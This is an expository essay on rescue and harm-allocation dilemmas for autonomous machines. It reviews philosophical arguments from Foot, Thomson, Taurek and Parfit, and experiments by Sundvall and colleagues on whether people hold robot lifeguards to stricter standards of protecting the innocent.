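# Which rescue and harm-allocation norms people expect autonomous machines to follow

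## The choice a machine faces and the rules in conflict

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or program that selects its own actions without a person choosing them at that moment. Self-driving cars are the familiar example, and rescue robots, which human operators have mostly controlled so far, could also become autonomous. Such a machine may face an emergency in which it cannot protect everyone, so it needs a rule for whom to save or put at risk. Philosophers have argued about rules of this kind for humans since at least the 1960s. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, a 2015 paper by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues in psychology and robotics, reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots.

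Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, built their experiments around a boating accident. On a cold autumn day, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three end up in the water, and the fisherman drifts away from the other two. A robot lifeguard has time to reach the fisherman or the motorboaters, but not both.

A robot that saves the most people goes to the two motorboaters rather than the one other person. Psychologists call this the utilitarian choice, after the moral theory that ranks actions by the total good they produce, but Sundvall and colleagues point out that a person can prefer this option without accepting the theory.

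The fisherman, though, did nothing wrong. Under the innocence norm, a rescuer saves people who are not at fault for an emergency before those who caused it, so the robot goes to him. Sundvall and colleagues use the broader name folk justice, because the norm could come from a wish to protect the innocent or from a feeling that wrongdoers should get what they deserve. In this accident both motives favour the fisherman. If everyone had been drunk, a wish to punish would be a reason to leave the larger party in the water, but a wish to protect the innocent would not.

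Under the equal-treatment norm, a machine ignores age, sex, status and other personal features when lives are at stake. The norm has two readings in the boating case. If it means that each life counts once, the robot rescues the two motorboaters. If it means that each person gets the same chance, the robot should toss a coin, an answer that *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) associates with the philosopher John Taurek. A coin toss saves 1.5 lives on average. A lottery with one ticket per person saves about 1.67, because either motorboater's ticket saves both, which gives them two chances in three. Both methods save fewer lives on average than always rescuing the larger party, which saves two.

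It is also unclear whether fault is a personal feature, since steering drunk is something the motorboaters did, while age and sex are facts about who people are. A designer could have the robot ignore age and status but still consider fault, or ignore all three.

Leben's *Ethics for Robots* takes another candidate, maximin, from John Rawls's political philosophy and applies it to self-driving cars and rescue drones. A machine that follows maximin compares the worst-off person under each action and picks the action under which that person does best. If anyone the lifeguard leaves is sure to drown, the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin gives a tie. But suppose the motorboaters wear life jackets and might last until another boat arrives, while the fisherman has none. Under maximin, the robot then goes to the fisherman because he would be worse off if left, regardless of his innocence.

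### A car in traffic

The lifeguard carries no passengers and did not create the danger, so the boating case leaves out some rules that matter on a road. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle describe a self-driving car in a city. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, and the car's sensors detect the pedestrian too late. Even if the car brakes, it will hit the pedestrian and most likely kill them. Swerving right would not help, because the car would bounce off parked cars. Swerving left would take it into open space but also toward oncoming traffic, and if those drivers cannot brake in time, the crash may be worse than hitting the pedestrian. The car also has a duty to its passenger.

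A car that prioritizes its occupants brakes and stays in its lane, because hitting a pedestrian endangers them less than a head-on crash would. A car that follows a rule against causing harm by acting also stays in its lane, because swerving would endanger people in the oncoming cars who were safe until then. Psychologists call a choice deontological, after moral theories based on duties, when it follows a rule against harming even if more people die as a result.

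Some people would have the car favour whoever obeyed traffic law. The description of this case doesn't say whether the pedestrian had right of way. A pedestrian who did has a strong claim to the car's protection, while one who ran against a red light has a weaker claim than the drivers keeping to their lane. This norm seems similar to the innocence norm, but the two can give different answers. A child who chases a ball into the road breaks a traffic rule, yet it would be odd to call the child culpable in the way the drunk motorboaters are.

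Even counting lives is harder here than at sea, because nobody knows how the swerve will turn out. Suppose staying in the lane would certainly kill the pedestrian and a head-on crash would kill two people. Swerving then kills fewer people on average only if the chance of a crash is below one half.

| Rule | Boating accident | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | Motorboaters | Swerve if that lowers the expected number of deaths |
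| Save the innocent | Fisherman | Depends on who caused the danger |
| Equal treatment, each life counting once | Motorboaters | Same as saving the most, whoever the people are |
| Equal treatment by lot | Either party, by chance | Either action, by chance |
| Maximin | A tie, unless chances of survival differ | Swerve if that leaves everyone a better chance than the pedestrian now has |
| Protect your own passengers | Does not apply | Brake in lane |
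| Do not harm by acting | Allows either rescue | Brake in lane, on the usual reading |
| Favour those who obey the law | Fisherman, if the drunk steering was illegal | Depends on who had right of way |

### The trolley problem and two kinds of dilemma

Most experiments on machines that may harm one person to save several derive from a philosophical puzzle. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one. The tram will kill whoever is in its way. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both exchange one life for five, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, and most of us find the judge's act appalling.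 Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch, and the judge with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. She used the name "trolley problem" for the question of why the bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. Psychologists often replace the surgeon case with a footbridge case, as in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), where the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off the bridge into its path.

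Thomson asked what the bystander *may* do, and noted that people who think he may intervene disagree about whether morality requires him to. A person can leave that question open, but a programmer has to settle it because the machine must either intervene or not.

The boating accident is a rescue dilemma, in which the agent can save one party or another but not both, and either choice is an action. Foot also gave an example of this kind, in which a doctor has enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. The doctor who gives it to the five is, in her phrase, "weighing aid against aid". A doctor who killed someone to make a serum from the body would be weighing an injury against aid. The switch, the surgeon and the footbridge are sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can prevent several deaths only by causing the death of someone else.

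Sacrificial dilemmas differ in how the one death comes about. Thomson proposed asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted, though she went on to find this test too simple. The bystander could still save them by turning the trolley, so the death is a side effect, but the surgeon could not, because he needs the young man's body as a means. In Scheutz and Malle's version, a repair robot can divert a runaway mine train with four miners aboard onto a side rail, where it will hit a fifth miner and be slowed by the impact. The robot needs the fifth miner to be there, so this case is closer to the surgeon's than an ordinary switch case would be.

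The difference between rescue and sacrifice affects how experiments should be interpreted. In the usual switch story, the utilitarian choice is to act and the deontological choice is to do nothing. If people approve of a robot that throws the switch, they may want it to save the most lives, or they may just dislike a robot that stands idle in an emergency. Sundvall and colleagues chose the boats partly to remove that ambiguity, since the lifeguard acts in both versions. But their rescue story cannot show what people think of a machine that kills.

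A self-driving car does not fit neatly into any one of these families. Because the car itself will hit someone, its position is closer to the tram driver's than to the bystander's. Foot held that the driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and that since he cannot keep both, he should do the least injury he can. Thomson added that a driver who does nothing still drives his trolley into the five. On that view, a car that stays in its lane also harms by acting, so the rule that seemed to forbid swerving no longer clearly settles what the car should do.

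### What people expect, would do and blame

People who "expect" a robot to save the fisherman may be predicting that it will, based on a guess about how its engineers think, or demanding that it do so. Only the demand is a norm. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, Malle (2021) uses the term "norm judgments" for views about what an agent may, should or must not do. People typically make these judgments about future actions, and mostly as yes-or-no matters.

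Blame judgments concern what has already happened, and they come in degrees. On Malle's account, people who assign blame ask whether the agent caused the harm and whether it meant to. If the harm was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons; if not, they ask whether the agent could and should have prevented it. In many studies, participants also judge whether an act was morally wrong. Malle treats this as a separate judgment, which marks an intentional act as a violation without saying how much the agent is to blame.

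Suppose the robot lifeguard rescues the motorboaters because its cameras could not show who had been drinking. An observer may think it should have saved the fisherman and still blame it very little. A study that measured only blame would miss the observer's norm, so Scheutz and Malle asked about the same decision twice, first as a choice between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong" and then on a blame scale from 0 to 100.

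Malle treats answers to "Would you do it?" as imagined decisions and keeps them separate from moral judgments. A swimmer on the shore might believe that the fisherman has the better claim but swim to the motorboaters anyway because one of them is her brother. The gap between judgment and decision also matters commercially for cars, since a person can approve of a rule for everyone's car but not want to ride in one that follows it.

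A survey cannot measure what is right. If nine in ten people wanted the robot to save the fisherman, designers would learn what the public demands of the machine, but the result would not settle whether he has the stronger claim.

### How to read a vignette experiment

Much of the experimental evidence comes from vignettes, short written stories in which researchers change a few details. In the four versions of the first boating experiment, either a human or a robot lifeguard rescued either the fisherman or the motorboaters. Each participant read one randomly assigned version. Random assignment spreads differences in age, temperament and opinions about robots roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the changed details are the likely cause. Participants rated five statements about the decision from 1 to 7, for instance that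 it was morally acceptable. Sundvall and colleagues reversed the ratings for critical statements, then averaged all five ratings into one approval score. Other experiments show the same person several versions, which makes differences easier to detect, but one answer can influence the next.

A one-point gap on such a scale is hard to interpret unless you know how widely individual answers vary. Researchers therefore often report an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. If one group averages 5.0 and the other 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a statistics primer, advises against relying on those labels and suggests a plainer alternative,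 which is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 makes that chance about 64 percent, where 50 would mean no difference.

To find out whether people hold robots to different norms, researchers look for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one detail depends on another. In an invented example, readers rate a human lifeguard 6 for rescuing the fisherman and 4 for rescuing the motorboaters, but rate a robot 5 for either. The choice of whom to rescue changes the human's rating by two points and the robot's by none, and this difference is the interaction. Comparing only the average ratings would miss it, because both are 5.

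Interactions are hard to estimate precisely because each of the four averages has its own error, and every detail a researcher adds makes this harder. Sundvall and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern for humans and robots also changed with who had been drunk. Their simulations showed that a direct test would need an unfeasibly large sample unless the effect was much larger than their earlier ones, so they planned a set of narrower comparisons alongside it.

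## Philosophical arguments for and against each rule

One argument for sending the robot lifeguard to the two motorboaters is that two deaths are a worse outcome than one, and an agent who can prevent either of two bad outcomes, but not both, should prevent the worse one. Taurek (1977) rejected the first premise in *Should the Numbers Count?*, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was wrong and, if so, where his mistake lies.

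### Whether the numbers count

Taurek borrowed Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either five patients or one, whom he called David. If the drug belongs to David, Taurek thinks David may use it, because none of the five has a claim on it and so he wrongs nobody. The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that if David may put his own survival first, anyone without special obligations to the five may put it first too. It follows that an outsider who owned the drug would have no duty to give it to the five.

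Taurek reaches the same conclusion by considering friendship. Many people think the drug's owner could give it to David instead of the five because David is a friend. But a preference doesn't cancel a real duty. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers could not give it to a foreign friend instead. If liking David is enough to make saving him permissible, Taurek reasons, the owner never had a duty to save the five.

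Both arguments rest on Taurek's refusal to add up different people's losses. He would rescue five valued objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But people matter to him because of what each stands to lose, and no one in a group of five loses more because the other four die too. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" If everyone were a stranger to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each person a 50 percent chance, even with fifty people on one side. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek never says anyone *must* flip a coin. On Taurek's view, the lifeguard has to rescue somebody but may choose either side.

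Elizabeth Anscombe had already reached a similar view in a note that followed Foot's essay in the same journal. She argued that if a rescuer takes a boat to one person stranded on a rock rather than to several on another, none of those left behind can complain, because the boat was saving someone who needed it. Each of them could have complained if it had stayed idle. Anscombe accepted that "because they are more" is a good reason to help the larger group, but denied that a rescuer who ignores it acts badly.

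Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that David's permission to save *himself* does not extend to other people, who would not be giving up their own lives. Most people agree that you may keep your own arm rather than save a stranger's life. If that permission extended to others, Parfit argues, a rescuer with nothing at stake could save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this, but few others would. Parfit treats friendship in a similar way, since the death of someone you love is a heavy loss to you, and that loss can explain why you may save them.

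Parfit also thinks it makes sense to talk about sums of suffering. One person can suffer more from fifty minor headaches than from a single migraine. Fifty people with one headache each also suffer more in total than one person with one headache, although nobody feels the total. He summarized his view as "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that a coin toss has some merit but thinks the extra lives outweigh it.

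A lifeguard robot has no friends and no life of its own to protect, so the permissions Taurek starts from don't apply to it. But his doubt about adding up different people's losses applies to a robot as much as to a person.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to meet that doubt without adding anything up. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, notes that Scanlon's theory, on which we must be able to justify moral principles to each individual, rules out appeals to the combined claims of different people. Their tie-breaking argument compares claims one at a time. In the boating case it runs as follows:

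1. If only the fisherman is in the water, the robot must save him.
2. If one motorboater is in the water too, and the robot can reach only one of them, it may save either. The motorboater's claim balances the fisherman's.
3. Now add the other motorboater, close enough for the robot to save both.
4. If the robot may still go either way, it is choosing just as it would if the newcomer were not there.
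5. The newcomer can fairly object that this rule gives weight to the other two lives but not to theirs.
6. So the newcomer's claim must break the tie, and the robot must save both motorboaters.

Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, denies step 4. Even on Taurek's view, the newcomer changes what the robot may do, because it may now save the newcomer, and must if it goes to the motorboat. Doggett adds that under the save-the-most rule, a fourth person beside the motorboaters would not change the robot's destination either, yet nobody thinks that rule ignores the fourth person.

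He also doubts that claims combine as step 6 requires. Suppose a rescuer can save either Fred's life or George's, and saving George leaves enough medicine to save Helga's finger. If Helga's claim breaks the tie, the rescuer must let Fred die for the sake of a finger. Kamm rejects that result as disrespectful to Fred, and Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend a similar verdict about her case in which the lesser claim is a sore throat. Letting the sore throat decide would deprive someone of a 50 percent chance of living, which they think no number of sore throats can outweigh. Doggett's challenge is to say how large the extra loss must be before it counts, without relying on our prior opinion about whom to save. This is a gap in the argument, but it matters less in the boating case, where the extra loss is a life.

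Kamm also argues by comparing outcomes. Saving both motorboaters is better than saving only one of them, since one person gains and nobody loses. Saving only one motorboater is exactly as good as saving the fisherman, since the only difference is who lives. So saving both is better than saving the fisherman. Muñoz replies that Taurek can reject the claim that saving one motorboater is exactly as good as saving the fisherman. Two careers may be so different that neither is better, and a small pay rise in one need not settle the choice. Taurek could say that lives are on a par in the same sense, without being interchangeable.

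Muñoz concludes that equality cannot settle the dispute. He compares saving the most people with majority rule, and Taurek's view with a rule that lets any voter block a decision. Swapping the voters' names doesn't change the outcome under either rule, so both treat voters as equals. They differ in whether one more vote can break a tie. Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can refute it. If he is right, a designer who adopts the equal-treatment norm still has to decide whether the number of people saved should matter.

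Scanlon objects to the lottery with one ticket per person, arguing that a rescuer who has given each person's claim its full weight has no reason to leave the result to chance. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, argues that such objections fail to show that the lottery is unfair.

### Harming and failing to save

Foot wanted an alternative to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that an agent may sometimes cause a death as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at that death. She imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. The staff would not be aiming at this patient's death, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot's explanation was that negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, are generally stricter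 than positive duties, which are duties to help them. She thought there was something wrong with failing to prevent deaths from hunger abroad, as most people do, but that sending poisoned food would be worse.

Thomson argued against this explanation with the case of a bystander at a switch, who kills one person if he turns the trolley and lets five die if he does nothing. Foot's principle seems to forbid turning it, but Thomson thought the bystander may do so.

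Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a "distributive exemption," under which an agent may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer if the means do not infringe an important right of the few. If lethal fumes from a building next door are drifting toward five patients, the staff may deflect them toward one, but they may not make new fumes to save the five from something else. Pushing a man off a footbridge into a trolley's path does redirect the threat onto him, but the push itself violates his rights.

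Thomson did not think that using a person explains the moral difference between the bystander and the surgeon. In her loop case, the side track curves back toward the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person there. The bystander needs that person's body, as the surgeon needs his patient's, but she thought it was still permissible for him to turn the trolley. She admitted that it was not clear to her why this exemption should exist. She also suspected that the bystander wrongs the person he kills, even if turning the trolley is permissible, because that person never volunteered to die.

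Thomson later changed her mind. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that morality does not require him to sacrifice himself, but that if he would not do so, he may not sacrifice someone else. Kamm (2024) examines this later view in a lecture on who turns the trolley, while *Thomson's Trolley Problem* calls it illuminating but mistaken. The argument is hard to apply to a machine, which has no life of its own to sacrifice instead of the workman's.

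The distinction between positive and negative duties doesn't help the robot lifeguard choose, because it has a positive duty to help each party and would breach no negative duty by saving either. Whichever it saves, it injures nobody, redirects no threat and takes nothing from the people it leaves. Foot thought it obvious that the rescuer should then save the larger group, but Taurek and Anscombe dispute this. The distinction would matter if the robot pulled off the fisherman's life jacket to keep the motorboaters afloat, because it would then be injuring him to help them.

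### Whether fault weakens a claim to rescue

Thomson allowed that fault could reverse the usual verdict. In her example, the five on the main track are Mafia members dressed as workmen who tied the one man to the side track, hoping that a bystander would turn the trolley onto him. It would then be morally preferable for the trolley to hit the five. Foot also thought it might matter whether a victim was uninvolved in the disaster. Neither developed a theory of fault, but the innocence norm has at least two possible foundations.

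One argument is based on fairness. The motorboaters could have stayed sober, while the fisherman had no comparable way to avoid the crash. If someone has to be harmed because of their choice, it seems unfair for it to be him. The general idea, which philosophers call luck egalitarianism, is that people should not be worse off because of bad luck but may have to bear the consequences of their own choices.

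The other is liability. Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers toward a pedestrian through a freak fault. McMahan holds that the driver is not to blame but became responsible for the threat by choosing to drive, so if one of them must die, it should be the driver. McMahan was writing about self-defence, but the reasoning extends naturally to rescue. Liability differs from punishment because it matters only when someone has to suffer the harm, so it gives a robot that can save all three people in the water no reason to leave the motorboaters there.

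A critic can object that death is grossly disproportionate to drunk boating, which courts punish with fines or prison. Defenders will answer that the robot is not punishing anyone, since it would save the motorboaters if it could. That answer works best with one person on each side, because one person will die whichever side the robot saves. With two motorboaters, the robot accepts an extra death because they were at fault, and defenders need to explain why negligence makes their lives count for so much less. Neither the fairness argument nor the liability argument establishes how many negligent people one innocent person should outweigh.

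The robot may also be wrong about the facts. Cold water can make a sober person confused and slur their speech, so the signs of drunkenness are unreliable. Only one of the motorboaters can have been steering when they crashed, and the other may have begged the driver to slow down. A court would hear evidence and a defence, and a convicted person could appeal, but the robot has only a few seconds to decide and nobody can reverse its decision. One could reply that a court needs strong proof because it can let the defendant go, whereas the robot must leave somebody behind. Weak evidence might then be enough to break a tie, but it is a poor basis for letting two people die instead of one.

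Doctors have argued over a similar question about scarce organs. In 1991, Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler proposed that patients whose livers failed because of alcoholism should have lower priority for transplants than patients who were not responsible for their illness. Carl Cohen, Martin Benjamin and their colleagues replied that medicine does not normally ration care by moral virtue, and that singling out alcoholics would be unfair. It is also unclear how freely people with an addiction choose to drink.

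Fault matters more in the boating case than in the transplant case. The motorboaters put the fisherman in the water and now compete with him for rescue, whereas a drinker with liver disease did not make the other patients ill. Still, Elizabeth Anderson used a road accident to attack luck egalitarianism in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). In her example, an uninsured driver causes a crash by making an illegal turn, and the ambulance crew leaves him to die when they learn that he was at fault. Because the crew has no one else to save, the example counts more against refusing help to people at fault than against helping their victims first.

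### Known people and statistical lives

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money for a six-year-old girl's operation but hardly react to news that hospitals will decline for lack of tax revenue, causing a few more deaths. The girl is an identified life, while the future patients are statistical lives because some of them will die but nobody can say which.

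Suppose a town has one rescue robot. It can spend the day searching for a missing fisherman who will certainly die without it, or guard a beach where it lowers each of 500 bathers' risk of drowning by 0.4 percentage points. Guarding the beach saves two people on average, while the search saves one. Someone who compares claims one person at a time has a reason to prefer the search, since the fisherman stands to lose his life and each bather faces only a small extra risk.

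The obvious reply is that the bathers who drown will also be particular people with names, and their deaths will be just as real. It is also a mistake to confuse knowing who someone is with knowing how much danger they face. An unidentified person known to be clinging to a buoy would face the same danger as the fisherman, and learning their name would not strengthen their claim to rescue. Concentrated risk may matter morally, but favoring someone only because they have a known name or face seems more like Taurek favoring David because he likes him, and a public robot should not act on that kind of preference.

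Innocence is also separate from being identified. All three people in the boating accident are identified, but only the fisherman is innocent. The bathers and the drunk boaters who will crash next summer are all statistical lives, but the bathers are mostly blameless and the boaters will be at fault. People easily confuse the two properties because sympathetic examples usually have both. Schelling's girl is identified, innocent and a child, so we cannot tell from the donations which of these moved people. An experiment that compares an identified innocent victim with unidentified wrongdoers has the same problem.

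### One decision or a policy set in advance

Taurek considers a case that seems to count against his view. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south. A Coast Guard captain with the only rescue ship flips a coin and heads south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, but denies that this is because many deaths are worse than a few. He argues that the ship belongs to the islanders and they have equal claims on it, so the captain must follow a policy they could have agreed on beforehand.

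When people don't know where they will be, saving the most can be in everyone's interest. Suppose one of six people will be alone and the other five will be in a group, and each person is equally likely to be the one alone. Saving the larger group gives each of them a five-in-six chance of survival, compared with one in two for a coin toss. This argument doesn't require anyone to agree that five deaths are worse than one. It is probably the best argument for allowing a policy to follow a different rule from a single choice, and it applies well to a lifeguard robot that a town buys for everyone. Even someone who accepts Taurek's view of the drug case could want that robot to save the most people.

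The argument weakens when people know their positions. Islanders in the south would be paying for a ship that always goes north first. Taurek thinks they could hold out for a fairer policy or a lower price. Parfit answers that the ship should still save the larger group, but the people who benefit should pay the others' share. However, this would do little to compensate southerners who drown.

On the other side, the argument for applying the same rule is that a policy takes effect only through particular acts. The person a machine leaves behind is entitled to a justification, and it isn't enough to say that the programmer decided last year. Nor is it enough to say that people would have agreed to the policy, since they didn't actually agree to it. Thomson raised this problem about track workmen, who don't agree to be killed by a trolley when they take the job. She added that the bystander's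 choice would look just as permissible if the people on the tracks were children, who had accepted no risk at all.

Thomson's surgeon case, in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs, strengthens the objection. If six people were equally likely to be the visitor or any of the patients, a policy of operating would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeon may not operate. John Harris explored a scheme of this kind in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), and most readers find it hard to accept. So improving everyone's chances in advance is not enough to justify whatever a machine later does. A defender of advance policies can limit the argument to rescue, where the machine fails to help some people but doesn't injure them, but that argument would not cover a self-driving car that hits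 someone.

Advance notice also affects the argument about fault. If a town announces that its robot will rescue innocent people first, boaters can take that into account before they drink. They can't then complain that nobody warned them, though the robot could still misjudge who was drunk. A promise of safety, by contrast, can strengthen the complaint of someone who is harmed. In one of Thomson's cases, a mayor invites hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guarantees that no trolley will come that way. She thinks the mayor must not turn a trolley onto a patient there, even to save five workmen. A carmaker that promised pedestrians its cars would never swerve onto the pavement would be in much the same position.

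For cars, whether people have reason to accept a rule depends heavily on whether they expect to be both passengers and pedestrians. Someone who drives to work and walks to lunch might accept a policy that minimizes deaths, since it improves their overall chance of survival. Someone who never rides in a car has no such reason to accept a policy that protects passengers first, and is in the same position as the islanders in the south.

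## Experiments on whom a robot should rescue

Sundvall and colleagues used the boating accident to test whether people think two negligent people should outweigh one innocent person. They presented it to 3,752 participants in seven experiments, and to about 19,000 visitors to the website of Finland's public broadcaster, Yleisradio. They concluded that people care more about who caused the accident than about how many survive it, and that people judge some decisions more harshly when a robot makes them. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for this story. The second calls for more caution, because the decisions that people judged more harshly when a robot made them changed from one experiment to the next.

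### The first comparison of a robot and a human

Study 1 included 216 Finnish-speaking adults recruited through student mailing lists at the University of Helsinki. Most were women, and the average age was 27. When the lifeguard was a robot, participants rated saving the fisherman 1.01 points higher than saving the two drunk motorboaters on the seven-point approval scale (*d* = 0.60). When the lifeguard was human, the gap was only 0.31 points (*d* = 0.17), which could easily be due to chance.

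The result for the human rescuer is uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from a slight preference for saving the motorboaters to a 0.8-point preference for saving the fisherman, so they don't establish that a human may save either party while a robot must save the fisherman. A better test is the interaction, which checks whether the robot's gap is larger than the human's. The result narrowly passed that test. If the two gaps were the same, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 4 percent of such experiments.

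The *d* values are also lower than they would be on the usual definition, which divides the gap by the standard deviation. Sundvall and colleagues seem to have calculated them from the test statistic and the size of the whole sample, although each comparison involves only part of it. This doesn't affect the gaps in scale points. The usual definition gives a *d* of roughly 0.8 for the robot and 0.25 for the human.

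### Drones, androids and a rich motorboater

Participants in Study 1 had to imagine what the robot looked like and how it thought, so the researchers ran two more experiments at a library in central Helsinki. Study 2a, with 186 participants, compared a human lifeguard with a floating robotic drone that could only follow its programming and an android with a humanlike body that could think independently. Approval for saving the motorboaters was 0.72 points lower for the android than for the drone and the human taken together. When the lifeguard saved the fisherman, approval did not reliably differ.

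The android had both a humanlike body and a humanlike mind, so either could explain the result. Study 2b, with 266 participants, therefore swapped the minds so that the drone thought for itself and the android only followed its programming. Participants preferred saving the fisherman by 1.36 points when the rescuer was the android and by 0.99 points when it was the drone. When the rescuer was a human, the difference was 0.39 points and again not reliable.

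Across the two experiments, people were stricter with every machine except the drone that had neither a humanlike body nor a humanlike mind. Perhaps either feature is enough to make people stricter. But Study 2a had only about 31 people per version, so this exception could be due to chance.

These early studies also warrant caution more generally, because the interactions in Studies 1, 2a and 2b all had *p*-values of about 0.04, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. Three such results in a row are a little odd, since experiments with ample statistical power to detect a real effect should produce some much smaller values.

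Study 2c tested whether people had sided with the fisherman because motorboat owners sound rich. Its 446 English-speaking participants, mostly from the United Kingdom, considered a choice between saving one drunk motorboater and saving one fisherman. One word in the story gave the motorboater high or low social status. Participants approved of saving the fisherman 0.43 points more when the motorboater had high status than when he had low status. They also seemed to approve less of saving the motorboater when he had high status, but this difference was not reliable. These effects were small compared with the effect of fault, which accounted for 46 percent of the variation in approval that the other factors left unexplained.

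Study 2c put one person on each side, so saving more lives could not justify either choice. This makes it the purest test of innocence in the series, yet participants did not reliably treat robots and humans differently. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that the study may have lacked the statistical power to detect a difference, or that people agree more when the answer seems obvious. Either could be true, but if people particularly wanted robots to protect the innocent, one would expect that preference to appear in this study.

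### The public survey

Study 3 was part of a survey that Yleisradio opened on its website in April 2020. Respondents first read about the drunk motorboaters and rated how acceptable it would be for the robot to save each party. They then did the same for an accident in which a motor had malfunctioned and nobody was to blame.

| Accident | Saving the fisherman | Saving the two motorboaters |
|---|---|---|
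| Motorboaters drunk | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| Nobody at fault | 4.93 | 5.10 |

Respondents disagreed somewhat, which the averages on the 1-to-7 scale don't show. When the motorboaters were drunk, 72.5 percent of respondents gave saving the fisherman the highest possible rating and 36.8 percent gave saving the motorboaters the lowest, but 12.8 percent found saving the motorboaters fully acceptable.

When nobody was at fault, the extra life hardly affected the ratings. The gap in ratings between the two rescues was 0.17 points, compared with 3.38 in the first accident, and more than a third of respondents gave each rescue the top rating. This somewhat resembles Taurek's view that a rescuer may save either group, although someone who thinks the robot should save two people might still find it acceptable to save one. Respondents rated how acceptable each rescue was, so the survey can't show how many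 would have chosen the larger group if they had to pick.

The survey was large but was not an experiment. Anyone who visited the page could answer, respondents could skip questions, and everyone saw the drunk version first. Thinking about fault first may have led them to pay less attention to numbers in the second story. Yleisradio's survey also included no human lifeguard for comparison, because it was about robots and AI.

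### Separating fault from numbers

In Studies 1, 2a and 2b, the larger group was always guilty. People who disliked the robot's decision to save the motorboaters could have been objecting to their drunkenness or, less plausibly, to the robot choosing by the number of people saved. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed a version in which the lone fisherman was the drunk one.

For Study 4a, Sundvall and colleagues published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants, and kept 912 after removing careless responses. Each participant read about either a human or an android lifeguard, and either a drunk fisherman or drunk motorboaters. They then judged both possible rescues, in random order.

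Fault again had the largest effect, with participants rating it 2.32 points less acceptable to save the guilty party than the innocent one. Whether the innocent party was one person or two made a noticeable difference to how they rated the android, but not the human lifeguard. Participants found it 0.69 points less acceptable for the android than for the human to save a drunk fisherman and leave two sober people in the water. But they rated the android and the human almost the same for saving two drunk motorboaters instead of a sober fisherman.

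This result casts some doubt on the earlier experiments. In Studies 1, 2a and 2b, participants seemed to penalize robots for saving the two drunk motorboaters. With a much larger sample, that penalty disappeared, and a new one appeared for a decision the earlier studies had not included.

Study 4b repeated the experiment in Czech with 811 volunteers and moved the accident to a lake, because the Czech Republic has no coast. Approval of the android again fell furthest below approval of the human when the drunk fisherman was saved. This time the android also got less approval than the human for saving the drunk motorboaters, but the gap was only about half as large.

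In Study 5, fault no longer conflicted with saving more people. Its 915 participants read either that both parties had been drunk, or that both had been steering responsibly when sudden waves drove the boats together. Participants now clearly preferred to save the two motorboaters, whether or not the lifeguard was human. They judged the android more harshly than the human if it saved the fisherman, but not if it saved the motorboaters.

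| Study | At fault | Party saved | Android's acceptability minus the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Motorboaters | Two motorboaters | −0.06, not reliable |
| 4a | Fisherman | One fisherman | −0.69 |
| 4b | Motorboaters | Two motorboaters | −0.40 |
| 4b | Fisherman | One fisherman | −0.76 |
| 5 | Both or neither | Two motorboaters | −0.05, not reliable |
| 5 | Both or neither | One fisherman | −0.49 |

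In Study 5, people preferred to save the two even when everyone was drunk, so Sundvall and colleagues tentatively conclude that people are motivated more by a wish to protect the innocent than by a wish to punish. That seems right, although drunkenness may still have counted against the boaters. Participants found it slightly more acceptable for the android to leave two drunk people behind than two sober ones, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and it only just reached statistical significance.

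### Whether robots must put innocence first

The title *Innocence over utilitarianism: Heightened moral standards for robots in rescue dilemmas* can suggest that people want robots in particular to put innocence first. In an earlier abstract, Sundvall and colleagues came close to saying this when they wrote that people expect robots, more than human lifeguards, to save the innocent even if a larger number of negligent people die. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), a later paper from the same Helsinki group, goes further and describes saving the most lives as something people allow only a human to do.

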